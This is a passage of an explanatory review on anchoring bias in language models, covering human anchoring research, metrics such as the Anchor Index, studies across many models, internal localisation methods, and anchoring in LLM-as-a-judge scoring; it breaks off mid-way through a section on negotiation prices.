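# How anchor tokens bias language model answers, and where in the network anchoring forms

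## Anchoring, and three meanings of where a bias comes from

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards an earlier number, called the anchor, even when that number has nothing to do with the question. An earlier judgement, such as the mark another reader gave an essay, can also be an anchor. Psychologists have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s, and large language models show it too.

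Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence like "The slot machine stopped on 15" before a question whose correct answer is 27 days. A second version of the prompt used 49 instead. Neither number carries any information about the answer. Across 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind, all four models in the study leaned on average towards lower values after the low number and higher values after the high one.

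To measure how much of that lean the number causes, Owusu and colleagues used a control prompt that kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. Because both prompts contain the sentence, a difference between their answers can't be due just to an odd remark about slot machines.

### From a wheel of fortune to a slot machine

The best-known experiment on anchoring in humans comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the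 effect.

People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms and extrapolate from the partial result, which acts as an anchor.

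In the wheel experiment, people had to compare the anchor with the answer before estimating it. Comparison-question anchoring keeps that design. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ask a model how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the figure is higher or lower than 2,500. After the model replies with one word, they ask it for the number.

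In irrelevant-number anchoring, the prompt includes a number but doesn't ask for a comparison with it. The slot-machine prompt has this form, as does another of Huang and colleagues' items, which says "The slot machine stopped on 114" before asking about the weight of a pelican. The human precedent is *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996). In its first study, 116 students took part in a mock quiz show. Students in the anchor groups drew a slip of paper from a bag, supposedly at random, but the slip always read 1,930. Some compared that number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries, and students who had drawn 1,930 guessed higher than those who had drawn no number. From five studies, Wilson and colleagues concluded that an uninformative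 number can sway a judgement even when people aren't asked to compare the two, provided they pay enough attention to the number. Knowledgeable people were less susceptible, and warning people about the effect didn't help them avoid it.

In the comparison form, asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is not an absurd figure, so a model that moves towards it may be treating the anchor as a hint, which is not obviously a mistake. A number from a slot machine gives no such hint. The comparison question also adds other text that could affect the answer, such as the words "higher" and "lower" and the model's own one-word reply. Huang and colleagues also measure the two effects differently. In the comparison form, they compare answers after a high anchor with answers after a low one, while in the irrelevant-number form they compare answers with and without an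 anchor, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

### Two explanations from psychology

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. In later versions of the theory, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor of the range of values that seem plausible to them.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that this explanation can only work when the anchor lies outside the plausible range. They pointed to an experiment in which asking prices from $65,900 to $83,900 pulled estimates for a house actually listed at $74,900. All of those prices are plausible, so people adjusting from them would have no edge of the plausible range to stop at.

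Their alternative is selective accessibility, in which comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and that information remains easy to recall when the person estimates the quantity. For example, a person deciding whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north-south extent of the United States, while a person given 200 miles may picture only Louisiana.

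Strack and Mussweiler tested this against a simpler idea, that people treat the number itself as a candidate answer. They asked 32 students, a small sample, whether a landmark such as the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was above or below an anchor on one dimension, such as height, and then asked them to estimate either the same dimension or another, such as width. If the number alone caused the bias, changing the dimension should have made no difference. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed.

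Later research has cast doubt on both explanations. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor, but found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. The first study is a weaker test than it appears, because participants with a time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more time pressure than the others. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some model of adjustment to succeed. They regard selective accessibility as already falsified. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a single, failed attempt from 2019 to replicate *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, one of the studies behind that theory.

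These theories are at best a source of hypotheses about language models. Huang and colleagues offer selective accessibility as a partial analogy, and they call the comparison-question form "semantic priming" and the irrelevant-number form "numerical priming". Strack and Mussweiler had used "semantic priming" for a proposed cause of anchoring, so using it to name a procedure suggests a cause that no one has shown to be at work. A model's estimates can shift just as a person's do even if nothing inside the model resembles adjustment or recall.

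### How a number in the prompt reaches the answer

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Depending on the model, 49 may be one token or two. An anchor token is a token that carries the anchor. (The phrase has other uses in the literature that are not meant here: for "attention sinks", tokens that draw a great deal of attention whatever their content; for the label words in a prompt made up of worked examples; and for the key sentences in a model's written reasoning.)

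The models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, has 28. The vector that the model holds for one token position at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

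new hidden state = old hidden state + contribution of the attention heads + contribution of the MLP block

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head weighs that position and the ones before it, and copies in some of the information they hold. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small neural network, transforms the information already at a position, including whatever earlier attention heads have copied there. Arora (2022) stresses in *Some intuitions about transformers* that MLP blocks do not move information between positions, although they do most of the computation (80% of it in OPT-175B, a large model from Meta).

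This division of labour constrains any account of anchoring. The model computes its answer at the last position of the prompt, many positions after the slot machine's 49, and only attention heads can carry information across that distance. A head at the last position may read directly from the position of "49", or heads at the question's own tokens may pick up the number first and later heads may pass on a hidden state that the number has already altered. MLP blocks can reshape the information at any position along the way. Attention heads must therefore take part in anchoring, so showing that they do would not be a discovery. Researchers can find out which heads take part, in which layers, and what the MLP blocks do with the information.

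After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *t* is exp(*z*ₜ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the candidates, where *z* is the logit, so the ratio between two candidates' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3 and the anchor's answer has a logit of 2. The correct answer is then about 2.7 times as likely. If the slot-machine sentence raises the anchor's logit to 2.5 and changes nothing else, the ratio falls to about 1.6, but a test that recorded only the model's top choice would show no effect because the correct answer is still ahead. Studies of the mechanism therefore usually work with logits or probabilities.

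### Prompt, network and training

"Where does the bias come from?" can be about the prompt, the network or the model's training. People who study anchoring in language models ask all three questions, often in the same words, but evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

Where a bias comes from can mean which part of the prompt causes it. In the slot-machine example, the likely cause is obvious. In a comparison question, the number, the word "higher" and the model's first reply could each contribute. The direct way to find out is to change one part and keep the rest the same, as with the string of Xs. Input attribution is a more systematic method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of the prompt. It can do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average the difference a part makes over the possible combinations of the other parts. Both methods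 need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can identify the anchor as the cause without showing how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

If we take the anchor's influence as given, the question about the network is which layers, and which connections between components, transmit it. Observation alone cannot settle this, because a researcher may be able to read the number 49 off a hidden state in layer 20 even if the model makes no use of it there. Intervention gives stronger evidence. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. If putting the control run's activation into the anchored run undoes much of the anchor's effect, that activation carried much of the effect. Huang and colleagues used a form of patching on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,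 and Owusu and colleagues scored connections in four models.

Where a bias comes from can also mean which stage of training produced it. A model of this kind first learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which yields a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. To learn which stage produces a bias, researchers have to compare models that differ in their training, ideally in only one respect. Patching inside a single finished model can't identify the stage, because the final weights don't show which stage produced them.

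Evidence of this third kind is scarce. Owusu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that both base models already anchored, so instruction tuning cannot be the sole source of the effect in these two families. Tuning does seem to change the size of the effect. The tuned Qwen moved further towards both low and high anchors than its base version, while the tuned Llama moved further towards low anchors but less far towards high ones. The comparison does not show what in the first stage of training causes anchoring. Two possible causes are human writing full of anchored estimates and a general habit of reusing numbers from the context. Distinguishing between them would require comparing models trained on different text.

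These questions are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues open by describing cognitive biases as inherited from human-like features of the training text, which is a claim about training. They then use a patching experiment on the layers of one trained model to conclude that anchoring acts mainly in the early layers, meaning those close to the input. The layer where a bias acts doesn't show when in training it arose, since instruction tuning in the last week of training could introduce a bias that sits in the first few layers.

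## How far an anchor moves a numerical estimate

Showing that a number in the prompt shifts a model's answer is easier than finding the layers that carry the shift or the stage of training that produced it. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in two separate runs and change only the number. The model keeps no memory of the other run, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the number caused the difference. A person who has seen a wheel of fortune stop at 65 can't answer again as if they hadn't, so Tversky and Kahneman had to compare two groups of people instead.

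Models usually pick each token at random, according to its probability, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers account for this by collecting many answers to each prompt or by reading the probabilities directly.

A good control prompt is harder to arrange. Deleting the slot-machine sentence removes the number, but it also shortens the prompt, moves the question's tokens earlier and removes an odd remark about gambling, any of which might affect the answer. The row of Xs that Owusu and colleagues used largely avoids these problems. Researchers can also compare a high anchor with a low one, so that both prompts contain the full sentence and a real number, but this can't show which anchor moved the answer. Whichever control they choose, they also have to keep the instructions, question wording, answer options and sampling settings the same.

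With a comparison question, researchers can't hold everything else fixed while changing the anchor, because the model's one-word reply tends to be "higher" after a low anchor and "lower" after a high one. The anchor still causes the whole difference between the estimates, but some of its influence may pass through that reply.

### The Anchor Index and relative error

For comparison questions, Huang and colleagues use the Anchor Index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995 for experiments on people:

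Anchor Index = | (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |

The index is 0 when the two medians are the same and 1 when they are as far apart as the anchors.

One of Huang and colleagues' questions is how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use each year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, the low anchor is 3.65 and the high anchor is 10.85. Suppose a model's median answer is 5.2 after the low anchor and 8.8 after the high one (both medians are invented). The index is then 3.6 / 7.2, or 0.5. Medians of 6.9 and 10.5 would also give 0.5. If the model would have answered 6.9 with no anchor, then in this second case only the high anchor moved its answer, but the index alone doesn't show that.

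For irrelevant numbers, Huang and colleagues compare answers with and without the anchor, in pairs:

relative error = mean of | (answer with anchor − answer without anchor) / answer without anchor |

One such question is how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, preceded by a line giving the number of notifications on your phone as 514. If a model answered 15 without that line and 18 with it (these figures are also invented), the relative error for the pair would be 0.2.

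Both formulas take absolute values, which discards the direction of the shift. Huang and colleagues did this because a few questions produced negative indices, which would have distorted the average. But a negative index means that the answers moved in the opposite direction to the anchors. If the avocado medians were swapped, with 8.8 after the low anchor and 5.2 after the high one, the index would still be 0.5 and the question could still count as anchored. Relative error also leaves out the anchor's value. An Eiffel Tower answer that fell from 15 to 12, away from an anchor of 514, would score 0.2 too.

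Sampling noise also raises relative error, because absolute differences can't cancel out. For example, a model that ignores the anchor might answer 10 or 15 with equal probability. In half of the pairs the two answers match. In a quarter the answer goes from 10 to 15, an error of 0.5, and in another quarter it goes from 15 to 10, an error of 0.33. The average error is 0.21, even though the anchor has no effect. Noise affects the Anchor Index less, since the median of a large sample is fairly stable.

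### Eleven models on SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues' dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 comparison questions and 40 irrelevant-number questions. DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values. The annotators preferred questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is. Some comparison questions, such as how much you would pay for a cinema ticket, have no factual answer.

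For each question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers per condition, except for one model, for which they could afford only 30. They discarded the highest 15% and lowest 15% of answers, left out questions with fewer than 30 usable answers, and capped each question's score at 1. A comparison question counted as anchored if the two groups of answers differed significantly in a t-test (p < 0.05) and the index exceeded 0.4. An irrelevant-number question counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error exceeded 0.2.

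| Model (all instruction-tuned) | Anchor Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Relative error, irrelevant numbers | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
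| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% |

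The share of anchored questions falls from 60.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, to 22.0% in Qwen3-235B. The 60.5% figure is less reliable because many of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers to comparison questions were unusable. The only counts that fit its percentages are 22 anchored out of 36 irrelevant-number questions and 1 out of 2 comparison questions, with the other 58 comparison questions excluded. The same calculation leaves 44 comparison questions for Llama-3.2-1B, 29 for Phi-3.5-mini and 26 for Falcon3-7B. The overall column therefore mixes the two kinds of question in different proportions for different models, so it is safer to read the results for each kind separately.

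On that reading, the larger models differ from the smaller ones mainly in how they handle irrelevant numbers. The share of irrelevant-number questions that count as anchored falls from about two thirds in the two smallest models to 5.0% (2 of 40) in Qwen3-235B. Even if the numbers had no effect, a test at the 5% significance level would produce about two false positives in 40 questions, although each would also have to exceed the 0.2 threshold to count as anchored. Trimming makes false positives more likely, because an ordinary t-test on data without its extremes underestimates the noise. Qwen3-235B may therefore have little or no irrelevant-number anchoring. On comparison questions, the best models still count as anchored about a third of the time. That would make sense if they treat the number in a comparison question as a hint but have learned that a number from a slot machine is uninformative.

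Huang and colleagues put the human Anchor Index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor as much as people or more. Six of the eleven models average 0.4 or higher, but only two exceed 0.6, and only slightly. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions and a model's average depends on the absolute values and the cap.

### Does reasoning help?

The two models with the lowest overall shares, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o does not, but its overall share is close to theirs, and it did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on irrelevant numbers. These models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

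For more direct evidence, Huang and colleagues had a language model check each of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for explicit mentions of the anchor. Mentions were less common on questions where the anchor had little effect. The researchers infer that reasoning weakens the anchor's effect by bringing in other information. An equally good explanation is that the model could already answer those questions, so it had no need to discuss the anchor, and the anchor would have had little effect even without written reasoning.

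Other behavioural studies differ on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which they instructed the model playing the seller to anchor the buyer, and found that reasoning models were less prone to the effect. An earlier study by Lou and Sun gave models facts and expert opinions as hints. Anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the hint. Both results could hold if training a model to reason reduces anchoring but prompting it to reason does not. Testing this would require asking one model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off.

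### Confidence matters more than being right

An anchor might have little effect on a model because the model has learned the correct answer, or just because it strongly favours some answer, right or wrong. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. They took 50 factual questions and their anchors from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, a collection of anchoring experiments on people. One question asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The low-anchor prompt begins with a slot machine that stopped on 64, the high-anchor prompt begins with one that stopped on 79, and the control prompt has no slot machine.

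Owusu and Feldman did not let the models write their answers. For each question they fixed nine candidate answers, which for Gandhi run from 64 to 79, and computed how probable the model found each one. Long numbers take more tokens and so get lower probabilities, so they averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each candidate before applying the softmax function to the nine scores. From the resulting probabilities they calculated three quantities:

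- Confidence is the highest probability that any candidate has under the control prompt.
- Error is the distance between the true value and the probability-weighted average answer under the control prompt, relative to the true value.
- Susceptibility is the total variation distance between the control and anchored probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across the nine candidates. A value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability moved from some candidates to others.

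They did this for six models. Three are versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a distilled model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other three are the corresponding Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. With two anchors per question, this gave 600 observations.

More confident models shifted less. When confidence rose by one standard deviation, susceptibility fell by 0.037 in a regression on all the data and by 0.052 in a version that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Once confidence was included, error had no detectable effect in either regression (p = 0.48 and p = 0.74). These figures suggest that a model that was confidently wrong would shift about as little as one that was confidently right. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the set to 99 questions.

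The instruction-tuned Qwen is an exception to the result for error. In separate analyses of each model, its larger errors went with significantly larger shifts. Failing to detect an effect with 50 questions also does not show that accuracy makes no difference.

The result for confidence also partly reflects how logits convert to probabilities. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers and an anchor adds 0.5 to the logit of one of them. The probability of that answer rises from 50% to 62%. If the model instead favours the other answer by 3 logits, the same addition lowers the probability of its preferred answer from 95.3% to 92.4%. The logit change is the same in both cases, but the probabilities move about four times as far in the first. Owusu and Feldman measured shifts in probability, so their regression can't distinguish a confident model whose logits the anchor doesn't affect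 from one whose logits it does affect but whose lead is large enough to keep the probabilities nearly the same. This distinction hardly matters for predicting which answers will change, but it matters for finding the anchor inside the network, because in the second case its influence would still be there to find even when the answer barely moves.

### High anchors and post-training

High anchors had a stronger effect than low anchors. They moved 0.128 more probability in the instruction-tuned Qwen and between 0.023 and 0.056 more in the other five models, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six. The difference was largest when the model had medium confidence. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are generally more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upwards. But their regression does not include the distance between each anchor and the model's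 own estimate. In the question about Gandhi's age at death, which was 78, the high anchor of 79 was nearly right and the low anchor of 64 was far off. If many of the other questions also have high anchors that are closer to the right answer, those anchors may have worked better because they were more plausible.

Total variation distance has no direction either, so Owusu and Feldman checked it against the expected-value shift, which does. Overall, 82.5% of the shifts went towards the anchor. The percentages for each model are less uniform:

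| Model | Towards the low anchor | Towards the high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Llama-8B, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | 74% | 90% |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen, a low anchor was as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. On this evidence, the changes in its answers were instability rather than anchoring. Owusu and colleagues found that the same model moves towards low anchors on average, but both results can be true if the shifts towards the anchor are larger than the shifts away from it. The controls also differ. Owusu and Feldman's control prompt drops the whole slot-machine sentence, so their shifts include any effect the sentence has apart from the anchor.

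Owusu and Feldman also report that post-training, meaning instruction tuning or distillation, strengthens the link between confidence and resistance to anchoring. In the pooled data, a one-standard-deviation rise in confidence went with a fall in susceptibility of 0.084 in instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in distilled models. In base models the fall was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, both base models show the link when analysed separately, though it is weak in Qwen. Owusu and Feldman attribute this discrepancy to the two base models expressing confidence on different scales, which makes the link harder to detect when their data are combined.

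The effect of post-training is less consistent when the models are analysed separately. In Llama, the fall was practically the same for the base model (0.055) and the instruction-tuned one (0.053). In Qwen, it was 0.023 before tuning and 0.084 after. The distilled Qwen showed the weakest link between confidence and resistance, at 0.017, but it descends from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so it differs from the other two in more than distillation. The claim that post-training strengthens the link therefore rests largely on one model. The evidence is stronger that confidence predicts resistance, since this held within nearly every model tested. A developer could therefore use confidence to flag answers at risk from an anchor without knowing the correct answers.

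### Newer models

All of these models are old by now. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several recent ones, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. Every anchored prompt asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, but one version attributed the anchor to a random-number generator and the other to a "reliable reference source". This separates the effect of the number's relevance from that of the comparison question, whereas SynAnchors varies the two together. AnchorBench (Borjigin, Hermann et al., 2026), a benchmark that influenced Jhang's design, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

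Jhang's index uses logarithms and keeps its sign:

log anchoring index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

Logarithms make shifts comparable between questions with answers in the dozens and questions with answers in the billions, and a shift away from the anchor now lowers the average. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors would be 150 and about 67, and hypothetical estimates of 120 and 80 would give an index of 0.5.

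With random numbers as anchors, the average index was small for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, so that model's estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did, even though the prompt described the anchors as random. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b.

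The low scores do not show that newer models have overcome anchoring. Jhang had planned formal tests for gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash but dropped them after a preliminary round, because those models already knew too many of the answers to the SynAnchors questions, which Huang and colleagues had chosen for their obscurity. Jhang did test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b for anchoring on random numbers and found no significant effect, but this does not rule one out.

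*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. In its tests, gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0.000 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model that this was an anchoring experiment didn't reduce the effect. People usually fall between these extremes, because an anchor sways them even when they know something about the subject. The paper also raises the possibility that copying the anchor is reasonable when the prompt contains no other information about an invented quantity.

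So the same model can score close to 0 or close to 1 depending on whether it knows the answers. This may also explain some of the decline across the SynAnchors table, since larger models know more facts and an anchor would move their answers on fewer questions. To compare how strongly two models respond to an anchor, researchers would need questions on which both are equally unsure.

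## How earlier scores and suggestions move a model's judgement

Developers often have one language model grade another's output, which they call LLM-as-a-judge. The judge can't recall a grade the way it can recall the answer to a general-knowledge question. The anchor also tends to be an earlier judgement of the same work, which, unlike the number on a slot machine, may contain useful information.

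### Judges that see a prior score

In many automated systems, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and a draft that falls short returns to the judge after revision, sometimes with its old score still attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one.

They set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer of middling quality for each task, and the judges always saw that same text. This matters because in a live system the context can change the answer as well as its rating, a problem that *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) addresses for models that see one another's output. The judges gave scores from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

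- In C0, the prompt contains the task, the answer and the scoring rubric.
- In C1, it also mentions that the answer is a revision.
- In C2, it has a block of metadata with an attempt number from 1 to 4, the note about revision, and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior scores at random from 0 to 3.99, so they were unrelated to the answer's quality, but the prompt presented them as genuine. All were below the pass mark because only failed drafts would come back for another round.

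Eight models judged every task 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a valid score. For each model, Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated the difference between C2 and C0 on each task and averaged the 20 results. They calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks within each category. Treating all the responses as independent would have made the intervals far too narrow, because calling a model 100 times gives a precise average for one text but no information about other texts.

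| Judge | Mean shift, C2 − C0 | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.91 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.40 |
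| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two only just. Cohen's d divides the shift by the standard deviation of the scores, and by that measure Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1 moved most. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had the largest shift in points, but its scores were more spread out, and its wide interval means the effect varied a lot between tasks. The effect didn't shrink steadily with model size in the Llama family. The average effect across models was close to zero for code review (−0.047) and about −0.3 for each of the other categories.

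Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which might explain some of the drop. But Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task with an average C0 score between 3.0 and 4.5.

### How much of the drop is due to the number?

A judge that learns it is reading a revision may infer that someone found fault with the first version and mark the revision down, even without seeing a score. C1 measures this effect. For example, GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing answer an average of 5.00 in C0, 4.80 in C1 and 4.358 in C2. The note about revision accounts for 0.200 of the 0.642 drop, and the rest of the block for 0.442. The researchers picked this answer because it showed a strong effect, so the split may not be typical.

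The 0.442 difference between C2 and C1 measures the combined effect of everything the longer template adds. Besides the prior score, C2 adds the attempt number and changes the layout. A judge might mark down a fourth attempt whatever its last score was, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the prior score.

Comparing different prior scores within C2 better isolates the effect of the number itself. On the creative-writing answer, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Moving from C0 to C2 raised the probability that the score began with a 4 from 0.074 to 1.000, but the choice of prior score hardly mattered. If the judge's score were moving towards the prior score, it should have been lower with 1.0 than with 3.9. A small pull is still possible, because the first digit doesn't show changes after the decimal point. On a summarisation answer, however,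 each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.267 points, which is comparable to an Anchor Index of about 0.27. The attempt number was the same throughout, so this part of the effect comes from the prior score.

On the same summarisation answer, a warning to disregard the metadata cut that slope to almost zero, so the judge's score barely depended on the value of the prior score. But the metadata still lowered the judge's score by 0.457 with the warning, compared with 0.429 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.633.

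Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matched template containing an irrelevant number. One way would be to keep the C2 block word for word and change only the last line to "Prior score: 2.7", "Prior score: XXX" or "Record number: 2.7". Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of revealing the score, and comparing the first and third would show whether it matters that the number is a score. It would also help to test prior scores above 4, because general harshness towards revised work would not easily explain a rise in the new scores.

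Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) masked an earlier judgement in this way in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They had models choose between two latitudes for a city and then choose again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Even these two conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the prompt also had to explain the "xx".

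### Earlier ratings in the same output

A judge can also anchor on scores it has just written. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Anchoring isn't the only possible explanation for that gap, since a model that can't tell the two qualities apart would produce it even without seeing its earlier score. Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the order, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Agreement with the experts fell slightly, from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.368 when it came last.

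In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested this more directly on Brazilian school essays scored on five criteria. Sunkavalli measured "halo", the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria beyond what the quality of the essays explains. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in five of six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half of the halo therefore remained even when the judge had no earlier score to see. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained human raters.

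Earlier verdicts on other items can also affect a model's judgement. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the same conversation. The history changed the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points on average, and the standardised effect was about twice as large on items where the model had been unsure. The data don't clearly support Temkit's description of this as a pull towards the prevailing verdict, with an extra drift towards "no". By the paper's own formula, a mostly "no" history made "no" less common, and in a follow-up on two models every kind of history made "yes" more likely. The safer conclusion is that earlier verdicts disturb later ones, which is enough to support Temkit's advice to judge each item in a fresh conversation.

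### Opening prices

In a negotiation, the anchor is an offer from someone who wants to move the price. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online listings, twice per item in each of three conditions. The seller had no special instructions, or had instructions to open above its target price, or had those instructions while the buyer knew about the tactic. They scored each deal by the buyer's utility:

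buyer's utility = (buyer's highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (buyer's highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

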